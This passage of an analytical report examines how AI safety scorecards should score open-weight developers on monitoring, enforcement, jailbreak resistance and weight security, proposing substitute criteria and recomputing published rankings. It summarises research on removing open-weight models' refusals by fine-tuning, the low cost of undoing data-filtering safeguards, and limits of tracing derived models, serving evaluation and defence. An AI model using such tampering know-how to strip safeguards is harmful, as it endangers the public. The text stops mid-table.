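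The organisation also excludes some items where a hazard may remain. Its indicator on encrypting users' communications applies only to digital platforms, although somebody could also intercept telecoms customers' messages. Excluding items by company type is safe when companies can't easily change type. A messaging platform can't easily become a telephone company to avoid a question about encryption, but an AI developer can publish its weights in an afternoon. Someone scoring AI developers can still copy the organisation's practice of judging applicability service by service. An element can be inapplicable to one of a company's services and still count for the others, so a scorer can excuse a developer's downloadable models and still score its app.

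The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) standard for making websites usable by disabled people, give full credit for criteria that don't apply. W3C's guide to the standard, as quoted by Chuter in a mailing-list discussion, states that when there is "no content to which a success criterion applies, the success criterion is satisfied". The UK Department for Education's *determine conformance* gives the example of a website without audio or video, which satisfies the criteria on audio and video. The lack of captions on such a site doesn't disadvantage deaf visitors, because there is no video to caption.

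During the drafting of WCAG, White asked the working group whether a page without the relevant content should count as having passed, "albeit trivially". Chuter explained that otherwise the only possible results would be "Fail or N/A", and nobody could pass. That would be a problem because WCAG is pass or fail, and a website has to satisfy every criterion at a given level to conform. WCAG therefore counts a criterion as satisfied if it "does not evaluate to 'false' when applied to the page", a definition that Nevile (2018) discusses.

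Applied literally to AI, this definition would give every open-weight developer full marks for monitoring. A company with no API has no unmonitored API traffic, so the criterion is never false. The rule gives sensible results for websites because missing content cannot be a barrier to anyone. An open-weight model can still cause harm when there is no API traffic in which the developer could see it.

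The need for a pass doesn't carry over to a ranking either. A conforming website gains nothing over other conforming websites by trivially satisfying a criterion. In a ranking, a trivial pass earns the same points as a real safeguard, so it can put a developer ahead of one that implemented the safeguard.

The US Department of Defense also uses full credit in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking how well its contractors protect sensitive information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, an objective that is not applicable "is equivalent to the same assessment objective being assessed as MET". At Level 2, contractors start from the maximum score and lose up to five points for each requirement they fail, so they lose no points for an inapplicable one. The regulation's example is a five-point requirement to separate public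 systems from internal ones, which might not apply "if there are no publicly accessible systems within the CMMC Assessment Scope".

As with WCAG, the hazard in the example is absent, because an attacker can't get in through a public system that the contractor doesn't have. A second, practical reason to give the points is that contractors need the maximum Level 2 score before they can begin a Level 3 assessment. If assessors entered zero, a contractor with no public systems could never qualify, although it would be safer on this point than one that had such systems and separated them well. A safety ranking has no such threshold, so only the first reason applies. It supports full credit for leaks of conversations but not for monitoring.

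CMMC can also give full marks for a requirement that a contractor has not implemented. Assessors count an "enduring exception" as met if the contractor describes it, along with any mitigations, in its security plan. An open-weight developer could try to present downloaded copies of its model as a permanent exception to its monitoring. Giving full marks for exceptions may work for a certificate, since the assessment covers one contractor's whole plan and nobody compares its marks with a rival's. In a ranking, a developer that documented well why it lacked a safeguard would score the same as one that had it.

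A different part of CMMC does suit scorecards. A contractor may already have a ruling from the department's chief information officer that a requirement doesn't apply to it, but assessors will consider the ruling only if it is in the contractor's security plan. The contractor's own opinion is not enough, and scorecards shouldn't accept an AI developer's own opinion that a criterion doesn't apply to it.

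ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, permits some exclusions. An organisation that claims to conform must meet all the core requirements. The publisher's page for ISO/IEC (2022) states that "Excluding any of the requirements specified in Clauses 4 to 10 is not acceptable". The organisation can select from the security controls in Annex A, but it must write a Statement of Applicability that includes "the justification for excluding any of the Annex A controls", according to High Table's commercial guide, *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability*.

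For AI, what counts as a justification for excluding a criterion matters more than the permission to exclude it. *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, a note from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, explains that organisations should choose controls by whether they help keep a risk acceptably low. An organisation that doesn't need a control can say so in its Statement of Applicability, which an auditor will use to check its claims. By the same reasoning, "we hold no user conversations" is a good justification, but "we no longer have the means to monitor" is a poor one because the risk that called for monitoring remains.

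This reason applies well to safety scorecards too, even though ISO/IEC 27001 produces a certificate rather than a score with a denominator. The idea of core requirements that nobody may exclude also applies well. In a scorecard, these could include assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased weights, since every developer can do these things however it distributes its models.

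### What the score is meant to measure

How many marks to give depends on both the hazard question and whether the scorer wants the total to measure effort, practice or risk to the public. An effort score grades how well a developer has used the means available to it, which a foundation might want to know before giving a safety award. A practice score covers the protective work a developer actually does, and a regulator might use one to choose which companies to inspect. A risk score estimates how much danger the model poses to other people, whoever is responsible, and would be most useful to a government planning its defences.

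The table shows how each purpose applies to a developer that publishes its weights and runs no service. The last row covers the example in which the hazard disappears.

| Criterion | Effort | Practice | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| API misuse monitoring | Exclude | Score other work to find misuse | Zero |
| Account enforcement | Exclude | Score other work to stop known abusers | Zero |
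| Jailbreak resistance | Score refusals as released | Score refusals as released | Score the model with its refusals removed |
| Weight security, after publication | Exclude | Exclude | Count once, under the release decision |
| Leaks of user conversations | Exclude | Exclude | Full credit |

If the score measures effort, even the leak criterion should be excluded, because the developer did nothing to protect conversations it never had. An exception might be a developer that stopped collecting conversations to protect its users, because that decision was itself a safety effort and deserves marks.

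A risk score needs the most additional information, because a zero for monitoring shows that a protection is missing, but the danger also depends on what the model can do. A scorer could give monitoring more weight for models that performed well in tests of dangerous capabilities, and very little for models too weak to help an attacker. Without such an adjustment, the developer of a small, harmless model would lose as many points as the developer of a powerful one.

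Scorecards often mix the three purposes. In the AI Safety Index, the grading scale for Current Harms comes close to a risk score, while the criteria on whistleblowing policies and safety frameworks mostly concern practice. The index combines them in one overall grade, so no single treatment of the blank cells would be right for all of it. Reviewers could still agree on a treatment for each domain. For Current Harms, they would judge an open-weight model by what people can do with it after removing its refusals. For safety frameworks, they would judge the company by what it does before and after release with the means it has.

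When the hazard remains, the practice score is the only one that zero, exclusion and full credit all fit badly. A developer that can't see its users may still look for misuse by other means and warn the companies that build on its model. Zero and exclusion don't reward this work, and full credit gives the same mark to developers that do none of it.

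## Replacing a criterion with one that fits open weights

A substitute criterion scores an open-weight developer on safety work it can do. That work doesn't affect its score if the original criterion is marked zero, excluded or given full credit. A developer that can't read its users' prompts can still invite reports of misuse, and one that can't close accounts can ask a hosting site to take down copies that break its licence. These measures usually protect people less than the controls on a hosted model would, so the scorer also has to decide how many points they deserve.

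### Building a substitute

The scorer starts by writing down the criterion's purpose without mentioning servers or accounts. For example, the purpose of API misuse monitoring is to discover harmful use early, and watching API traffic is only one way to do that. A scorer who mistakes the method for the purpose will conclude that an open-weight developer can do nothing.

Next, the scorer lists what an open-weight developer can do for the same purpose. The UK AI Security Institute sorts the possible measures into safeguards built into the model, tools released alongside it, and procedures such as audits. For monitoring, a developer could run a channel for reporting misuse, look for derivative models (modified versions that other people publish), and report what it finds. Filters that come with the download are weaker because users can switch them off. The institute still considers them useful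 against accidents and unsophisticated users, so they fit a criterion on accidental harm better than one on determined attackers.

The scorer then needs evidence that outsiders can see, such as a published list of incidents with dates and the action the developer took. An internal team that reads hacking forums isn't enough, because nobody outside can check on it. Outsiders can also test a reporting channel by submitting a real fault and timing the reply. A channel may put off the people most likely to find problems if it lacks a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer one.

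Setting the scale is the hardest part, because equal points should mean roughly equal protection. One way is to describe what a hosted developer does to earn each mark, then find the description closest to what the substitute achieves. Suppose a host earns full marks for screening every request and stopping most abusers within days, and half marks for acting only on complaints. An open-weight developer with a good reporting channel also learns about misuse from complaints, but it cannot cut the abuser off, so its best result is worth a little less than half marks. This is a rough judgement, but readers can see how the scorer reached it and dispute it.

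The table applies the first three parts of the method to the four hosting-dependent criteria.

| Original criterion | Purpose | Substitute | Evidence a scorer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| API misuse monitoring | Discover harmful use early and learn how it works | Reporting channel; tracking of derivative models and reported misuse | Reply to a test report; dated incident reports |
| Account enforcement | Stop known abusers | Licence terms; action against violators on hosting sites | Published removal requests; whether the copies are still available |
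| Jailbreak resistance | Keep harmful output from people who seek it | Worst-case tests on a deliberately modified model; durability of safeguards under further training | Published design and results; repeat tests by outsiders |
| Weight security | Keep a dangerous model from people who would run it unsupervised | Protection until release; staged release; documented release decision | Description of security before release; dates of each stage; the decision document |

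### Monitoring and enforcement without accounts

Developers have some tools for tracing what happens to their models. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that check with little computation whether two models share an origin, and methods that reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone. Applying these methods to all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the site may receive thousands of new models a day. The methods also work less well on models merged from several parents. Some developers could instead add a watermark that identifies the model, but current watermarks that trace a model's output can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning.

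The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them. Because the technology cannot trace every copy, a scorer can ask for something more modest, such as a public record of the most downloaded derivatives that states which ones the developer examined and what it found.

There is little evidence on how much misuse this work catches. Casper and colleagues list misuse monitoring, incident reporting and policy enforcement among the ways to manage open-weight risk, but their review concentrates on technical safeguards and leaves these out. Without success rates, a scorer should give most of the marks for results, such as incidents the developer found and warnings it sent to companies that build on its model, and few for setting up an inbox for reports.

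A licence is weak evidence that a developer enforces usage rules. Özcan and colleagues note that standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache mainly cover copyright and redistribution, so a developer that uses one may have no usage rules to enforce. If a licence does restrict use, the developer still shouldn't earn marks for unenforced terms under a criterion about stopping abusers.

Developers can do more on hosting sites. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to reliably identify and remove models that violate their content policies. A developer that searches for violating copies and reports them could get some removed that the platform would have missed. The scorer can give a quarter of the marks to a developer that acts on complaints and half to one that also searches for violations and publishes the outcomes. Half is the maximum because removing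 a copy doesn't stop a known abuser the way closing an account can.

The scorer should choose a sample of copies that clearly break the licence and check whether the developer acted on them, rather than count removals. A developer with a popular model will have more violating copies to report than one whose model nobody uses, and safety researchers may need some of the modified versions.

### Testing the model that an attacker would make

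The criterion that replaces jailbreak resistance has to cover what an open-weight model can do after an attacker has modified it. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

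They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with web browsing.

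The cybersecurity training made little difference. The modified model may have improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, but it stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues thought most failures came from poor time management and trouble using tools, which training on hacking did not fix.

Testing only the released version of a model is not enough. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, which a scorecard would have recorded as perfect safety on that test. The modified version scored above the human experts.

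Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they used fairly little training data and simple tools. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, yet it chose the threshold, ran the fine-tuning and decided whether to publish. The evaluations with SecureBio only partly address this conflict of interest, since OpenAI prepared the modified model.

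The study still shows that a developer can run such a test and publish enough detail for a scorer to judge it. A possible scale follows.

| Mark | What the scorer finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | No published test of a modified model, or release of a model that crossed the developer's danger threshold |
| 0.25 | A statement that the developer tested a modified model, without design or results |
| 0.5 | Published design and results, including the attacker's assumed skill and budget |
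| 0.75 | The same, and the modified model stayed below a danger threshold set in advance |
| 1 | The same, and independent testers modified the model themselves and agreed |

On this scale gpt-oss earns 0.75. To earn the remaining 0.25, OpenAI would have had to let outsiders do their own fine-tuning before release. Full marks would be comparable to those of a well-defended hosted service, because in both cases an attacker either rarely gets an answer or gets little of value from it. Publishing a model that crossed the threshold has to score zero because testing measures danger without reducing it. Without that rule, a developer could earn half marks by carefully documenting that its model was dangerous and then publishing it.

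### How well safeguards survive further training

A model can also stay below a worst-case threshold because its safeguards are hard to undo. Trained refusals resist tampering poorly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored each model from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests, and kept the highest score from tampering that lowered the model's result on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74, including five that other researchers had specifically hardened.

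Hossain and colleagues then added seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model's other abilities intact. One of the five hardened models had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the original's, but its general knowledge score fell from 0.45 to 0.18. Some defences worked better against a much weaker attack, and one of these cut harmful compliance on a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) from 0.56 to 0.07. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with.

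These results are a reason to distrust inventors' claims about how durable their defences are. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim their defences withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more, while the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. A scorer can use the same kind of outside test. Hossain and colleagues published code that runs on any model from Hugging Face, so anyone with suitable computers could test several developers' models in the same way.

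Data filtering has done better. Developers remove dangerous material before training so that the model has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the UK AI Security Institute's claim that filtering is over ten times more effective than later defences. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The stricter filter, which looked for terms related to biological threats, removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

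The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, but they could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt. A second defence helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with dangerous documents in the prompt. The models were also small, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about knowledge, which is only a proxy for the ability to make a weapon.

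An attack that takes many training steps can still be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues concede that running the attack for longer would cost very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

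Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and the models got worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so the safeguard may be more expensive to undo in larger models.

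How much protection filtering gives therefore depends on whether attackers can get the missing data. The sequences in the protein experiment were readily available. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data could be the main obstacle for someone seeking weapons knowledge. They note that the research dataset they used to attack their models, with its accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous data might be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much data an attacker would need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes restoring the removed knowledge as quite expensive for an adversary, which is hard to reconcile with the $80 figure. The disagreement may come from differences in the models, the subject and the data each attacker is assumed to have.

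Newer methods may make it harder for an attacker to restore the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made a model actively worse at medicine, their test case, while it was learning everything else. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone, though that can still be a small amount of text.

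Filtering can also fail without anybody attacking the model. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar hosted model without that cut. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore poor evidence of protection.

Refusals that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove should earn almost no marks for durability, though they still count in the ordinary jailbreak test of the model as released. Filtering the training data can earn more if outsiders have tried to undo its effects and published how much effort it took. Such in-depth tests are rare, so a scorer may have to give a low durability mark for lack of evidence. The scorer should then take the higher of the worst-case and durability marks. Adding them would reward the same safeguard twice, because modifying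 a model for a worst-case test already includes trying to undo its safeguards.

### Protecting the weights until the decision to publish

The scorer can use the same scale to rate the weight security of open-weight and hosted developers before release. After release, an open-weight developer can no longer affect who runs the model, so the substitute criterion has to cover how the developer decided to release it.

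The gpt-oss model card gives scorers a record of how OpenAI considered two questions about the release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

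By contrast, Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published no assessment of its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Meta may have assessed the models privately, but a criterion on documented decisions can distinguish the two companies using only public evidence.

OpenAI's second question is easier to pass than the first. If every developer compares its model only with the best open model available, each can release a slightly more dangerous model and call the difference small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Full marks should therefore require a fixed threshold above which the developer would not have released the model, and a date showing that the developer set it before seeing the results.

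In a staged release, the developer offers the model to a small group, then a larger one, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. This gives the developer time to act on what it learns. Casper and colleagues also discuss more technical arrangements, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server, but they note that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts and that the constant exchange of data slows the model down. For a scorecard, ordinary early access is enough if the developer publishes the dates and says what it changed as a result.

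The scorer could give half of the weight-security points for protecting the weights before release and half for the release decision, including any stages in the release. If the rubric already has a separate criterion for the release decision, as the earlier sections recommend, the weight-security criterion should cover only protection.

This criterion can miss the most cautious developers. A developer that tests a model, finds it dangerous and keeps it private may leave no public record, while one that releases a model gets credit for explaining why. A scorer can reduce the problem by giving the same credit to developers that publish a decision to withhold a model.

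### Should the best substitute earn full marks?

Suppose Developer O does everything an open-weight developer can do about misuse. It answers reports promptly, tracks derivatives and gets violating copies removed. It still knows far less about its users than a good host does about its own, and it can't stop any of them. If O gets full marks for monitoring, a reader will think its users are as closely watched as those of the best host.

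A capped scale limits how many points a substitute criterion can add. In the example with 20 criteria, O gets 48 percentage points from the 15 criteria that apply to everybody, and the five disputed ones are worth another 25. Without a cap, perfect marks on the substitutes would bring O to 73%, the same total as full credit. If the scorer caps the substitutes at 0.5, they can add at most 12.5 points, and O can get no more than 60.5%, half a point above Developer C's 60%.

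The scorer can apply the cap by lowering any mark above 0.5 to 0.5, or by multiplying every mark by 0.5. With the first method, O's total would stay at 55.5% because it earned only 0.3 on the substitutes, but a developer that improved from 0.5 to 0.9 would gain nothing. With the second, O's 0.3 becomes 0.15 and its total falls to 51.75%. Multiplying seems better because every improvement still raises the score, and developers with different substitute marks don't tie at the limit. The next table uses this method.

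| Cap | O with its actual 0.3 | O with perfect substitute marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49.9%, third | 54.3%, second |
| 0.5 | 51.75%, second | 60.5%, first |
| 0.75 | 53.6%, second | 66.75%, first |
| None | 55.5%, second | 73%, first |

Developer W has 50%, so O ranks ahead of W on its actual marks if the cap is above about 0.27. With perfect marks, O passes C if the cap is above 0.48. A cap of 0.5 is therefore just above the point where the top two can swap places, and a scorer who chose it for convenience would also be affecting which developer could come first.

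A cap also weakens the incentive to publish weights to escape the hosted criteria. If *h* is a company's mark on the hosted criteria, *s* its mark on the substitutes, *c* the cap and *p* the share of the rubric these criteria make up, publishing changes the company's total by *p*(*cs* − *h*). With a cap of 0.5, a company that earns at least 0.5 as a host cannot gain this way. The host in the earlier example, which earned 0.2, would gain only if it earned more than 0.4 on the substitutes, compared with more than 0.2 without a cap.

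One good objection to a cap is that it puts part of the score out of O's reach whatever O does, which is a milder form of the objection to scoring O zero. Another is that a cap can hold O to a stricter standard than C, for example if the scorer gives C full marks for having a monitoring team, without checking whether it catches anybody, but halves O's marks because O's methods are imperfect. Hosted safeguards fail too, so a cap is fair only if hosts' marks also depend on results.

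No measurement supports any particular cap. The tampering studies express protection in dollars, training steps or compliance scores, while tests of hosted services usually count successful jailbreaks, and these measures have no common unit. A scorer who chooses 0.5 is making a judgement and should also show the ranking under other caps.

The scorer can avoid some of these problems by deciding separately for each criterion whether to cap the score. A cap is useful when the scale gives marks for an activity, such as running a reporting channel, that protects people less than the hosted control would. If the scale already measures protection, a cap counts the shortfall twice. Monitoring and enforcement need caps. The jailbreak scale above needs none because full marks require a modified model that stays below a danger threshold, and protection of weights before release needs none because an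 open-weight developer can do the same as a host.

Suppose 1.2 of O's 1.5 substitute points come from jailbreak resistance and weight security, and the other 0.3 from the remaining three criteria. If the scorer halves only the 0.3, O scores 54.75%, compared with 51.75% if the scorer halves everything. O keeps most of its credit because most of it came from work that protects people about as well as a host's would.

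How to score the reporting channel also depends on what the scorecard measures. If it measures effort, a cap makes little sense, because O has done all it could. If it measures risk to the public, the channel should get credit only in proportion to how much it reduces harm, which may mean well below half marks. Separate caps fit best when the scorecard measures practice.

### Ways a substitute can fail

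Some substitute criteria are so demanding that no developer meets them. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six families' documentation mentioned curating training data for safety, and only gpt-oss's reported tests of a tampered model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing the model afterwards. If a scorer made these three all-or-nothing criteria, all ten developers would get zero on each, so the substitution would not change their scores.

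Casper and colleagues say that their comparison table is not a scorecard, and that a developer may have taken a measure without reporting it. The reason a measure is missing also matters. Any developer with a hosted early-access service can stage a release, so a zero on that criterion is informative. Developers can also test modified models, as OpenAI and later Thinking Machines have shown. But no developer can reliably trace every modified copy with current methods, so a criterion that demands it would give everyone a zero. The scorer can keep the difficult criteria that somebody has met and give partial marks for the rest.

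Other substitutes are too easy to meet. A company can set up a reporting address in an afternoon, while a host's monitoring team needs staff, software and continuing work. Documentation can take just as little effort. Of the six model families that mentioned data curation in the comparison by Casper and colleagues, two did so in one to three sentences and one in a dedicated section. A criterion met by any data curation would give all three the same mark. It would also give that mark to gpt-oss, whose filtering had no clear effect.

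A scorer can check whether a substitute is easier than the original criterion by grading hosted developers on both. Hosted developers can also run a reporting channel, test a modified model and document a release decision, so the substitutes apply to them too. If hosts that do badly on the original do well on the substitute, the substitute is probably easier and needs a stricter scale. This check only compares difficulty, so the cap is still needed in case a substitute is as hard to meet as the original but protects fewer people.

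The same measure can also earn points in several places. O's test of a modified model might count as a substitute for jailbreak resistance, as evidence for its release decision, and under an ordinary criterion on dangerous-capability testing. Suppose one of O's 1.5 substitute points came from a test that had already earned a mark among the other 15 criteria. Without the duplicate, O would have 0.5 substitute points, and its total would fall from 55.5% to 50.5%, barely ahead of W.

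Overlaps like this are likely because open-weight developers do most of their safety work before release, and several criteria cover that period. Data filtering could count under training data and again under durability, where it might count a third time through the Future of Life Institute's fine-tuning indicator. Before giving any marks, the scorer should list each measure once and assign it to the criterion whose purpose it serves best. A staged release, for example, could count towards monitoring because the developer watches its early users, or towards weight security because it delays publication. The scorer should choose one and apply that choice to every developer.

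## Recomputing published rankings and reporting the result

Anyone can check how much these choices matter by recalculating published scores. The figures below are recalculated from marks published by the Future of Life Institute and Stanford CRFM, but neither organisation has issued the recalculated figures. In both organisations' indices, the treatment of hosting-dependent criteria mostly doesn't change the order of companies, and one missing test result has a larger effect on a ranking.

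### DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI in the transparency index

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, OpenAI scored 35 out of 100, DeepSeek 32 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues state OpenAI's score, and the project's website gives DeepSeek's. Meta's score follows from the average of 36.5 that Wan and colleagues report for the eight US companies other than IBM, since the other seven scores add up to 261. One passage of their paper gives Meta 28 and Anthropic 43, but those figures don't fit the average and probably come from an earlier round of scoring.

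OpenAI hosted the model that the team scored, while DeepSeek and Meta published theirs. Suppose a scorer excludes some criteria for the two open-weight developers but keeps all 100 for OpenAI. If neither developer earned points on the excluded criteria, DeepSeek passes OpenAI after nine exclusions (32 ÷ 91 = 35.2%) and Meta after twelve (31 ÷ 88 = 35.2%). Each point a developer did earn on an excluded criterion is also subtracted from its total, so it needs about three more exclusions to pass OpenAI.

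| Points earned on the excluded criteria | Exclusions DeepSeek needs to pass OpenAI | Exclusions Meta needs to pass OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 |

Whether excluding nine indicators is reasonable depends on which ones they are. Seven of the 100 indicators cover things a developer can't see or control once people run the model themselves: measures against theft of the weights, the amount of usage, its purposes, the countries it comes from, misuse incidents, the process for enforcing the usage policy, and how often the developer enforces it.

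Wan and colleagues publish each company's percentage for groups of indicators, which is nearly enough to work out the points on these seven. DeepSeek scored zero on every indicator in the groups on usage data and post-deployment monitoring, and it did not earn the point on theft. It earned three of the five points on acceptable use. Every company earned two of those, and the third was for one of enforcement process, enforcement frequency or regional differences in policy. DeepSeek therefore has zero or one point on the seven. Meta also has zero or one, depending on whether it earned the point on misuse incidents. OpenAI has between one and three.

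| Treatment of the seven criteria | DeepSeek | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 32% | 31% | 35% |
| Zero for open-weight developers | 31–32% | 30–31% | 35% |
| Excluded for open-weight developers | 33.3–34.4% | 32.3–33.3% | 35% |
| Removed for all 13 companies | 33.3–34.4% | 32.3–33.3% | 34.4–36.6% |
| Full credit for open-weight developers | 38–39% | 37–38% | 35% |

Removing the seven criteria for every company narrows the gap but puts neither DeepSeek nor Meta ahead of OpenAI, and DeepSeek ties with it at best. Giving DeepSeek and Meta full credit on those criteria puts both ahead of OpenAI, and DeepSeek might also tie with Amazon, which scored 39. With substitute criteria, DeepSeek would need three of the seven points to tie with OpenAI if it currently has none of the original seven, and four if it has one.

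Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) gathers the scored reports on all 13 companies, so a reader can look up the uncertain marks and replace these ranges with single figures. One of those marks could affect the ranking if a scorer also excluded the indicator on detecting machine-generated content, since users can leave out a watermark, and the one on safeguards in the developer's own products. DeepSeek earned neither point. With nine exclusions it would have 32 ÷ 91 (35.2%) if its third point on acceptable use was for regional differences, and 31 ÷ 91 (34.1%) if it was for enforcement. It would pass OpenAI only in the first case.

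A much longer list of exclusions would raise DeepSeek further. It scored zero on all 24 indicators in four groups: usage data, impact, post-deployment monitoring and downstream mitigations. Excluding all 24 would raise its score to 32 ÷ 76, or 42.1%, and move it from eighth place to fifth, ahead of Google and Amazon. But those groups include indicators for a public bug bounty and a way for users to send feedback, which any developer can offer. Someone who wanted DeepSeek to do well could choose such a list after seeing the scores and describe every exclusion as related to deployment.

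The two companies also earned their similar totals on mostly different indicators. Wan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and OpenAI received the same mark on 53 of the 100 indicators. Given their totals, both earned the point on 10 indicators, only OpenAI on 25, and only DeepSeek on 22. If a scorer removes a list of criteria for both companies, DeepSeek comes out ahead when the list contains at least four more of OpenAI's 25 than of DeepSeek's 22. Such a list is easy to write, and so is one that widens OpenAI's lead.

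None of this shows that DeepSeek's published score is wrong. Under the procedure for deciding applicability, all seven criteria apply to DeepSeek as a company, because it runs its own services and held the weights privately before release. Excluding them would be correct only for the downloaded copies. The calculation tests how much the result could change if a scorer mistakenly excluded them for the company.

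Disclosure changed scores much more than excluding the seven criteria does. AI21 Labs gained 19 points while the companies were responding to their initial scores, whereas excluding the criteria raises DeepSeek's score by at most 2.4 points.

### The fine-tuning indicator in the AI Safety Index

Under equal weights, the fine-tuning indicator can change an overall score in the Future of Life Institute's index by only about 0.08. It counts against the three companies that publish the weights of their flagship models, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral.

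The next table assumes equal weights and an F from every reviewer for each of the three companies on this indicator. The effect of excluding the indicator also depends on each company's grade for the whole domain, which the Institute publishes as a letter. All its letters are consistent with rounding down, so a C- stands for an average from 1.7 to just under 2.0.

| Company | Published score | Indicator excluded | Full credit | Place in every case |
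|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | fifth |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | about 0.49 | 0.55 | eighth |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.41 | ninth |

No company changes rank, because the gaps between scores are too large. Meta, ranked just above Z.ai, scores 1.32, and xAI, ranked just above DeepSeek, scores 0.65. For DeepSeek to pass xAI, reviewers would have had to raise its mark on this indicator from F to A+ and also give the indicator a quarter of the domain's weight instead of a ninth. For Z.ai to pass Meta, the indicator would need about 61% of the domain's weight.

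The reviewers' weights are not public, and a reviewer who sees open weights as the main danger in the Current Harms domain could easily have given the indicator a quarter of the weight or more. But the Institute averages the reviewers' grades, so most of the panel would have to do the same for the final grade to reflect that weight.

An indicator on safety frameworks counts for more, up to 0.18 under equal weights. Full credit on both fine-tuning and risk treatment (the framework indicator that covers monitoring after deployment) would raise DeepSeek from 0.47 to about 0.73, past xAI. There is no good argument for giving DeepSeek the risk treatment credit, though, because it could have published a framework and has not.

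The two closest scores are Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87. Not every reviewer graded every domain. If all seven graded a domain, one reviewer raising Alibaba's grade by a step, say from D to D+, would add about 0.007 to its overall score. If only four did, the same change would add about 0.013. Because the published scores are rounded, one reviewer's change of a step or two could reverse the order. The two companies are in effect tied, so which of them is fifth is not evidence about open and closed release.

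Because of the rounding rule, small changes in score can also change a company's letter grade without changing its rank. OpenAI received a C with 2.28, but 2.30 would have been a C+. Google DeepMind has 2.01, barely enough for its C. With equal weights, OpenAI would get a C+ if reviewers marked it about one grade point higher on any single indicator in Current Harms, and Google would fall to a C- if they marked it about half a point lower on one. Reviewers who noticed that the fine-tuning sheet leaves out Gemma's lack of tamper-resistant safeguards could reasonably have taken off half a point. That could have lowered Google's overall grade, even though the fine-tuning indicator can't change any company's rank.

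### Alibaba's missing test result

Alibaba's published average of 56.32 on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) benchmarks, where lower is better, comes from five results, while the other companies' averages come from six. Alibaba has no result for Agent Red Teaming, which tests how well AI agents withstand attacks, although its closed model could have taken the test. Meta has no results on any of the benchmarks.

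Alibaba's average would be 59.6 if it had scored 75.8 on the test, as Z.ai did, and 62.1 if it had scored 90.9, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's own average is 60.2. Leaving the test out for every company gives a fairer comparison.

| Company | Published average and place | Average without Agent Red Teaming, and place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.8, first | 32.9, first |
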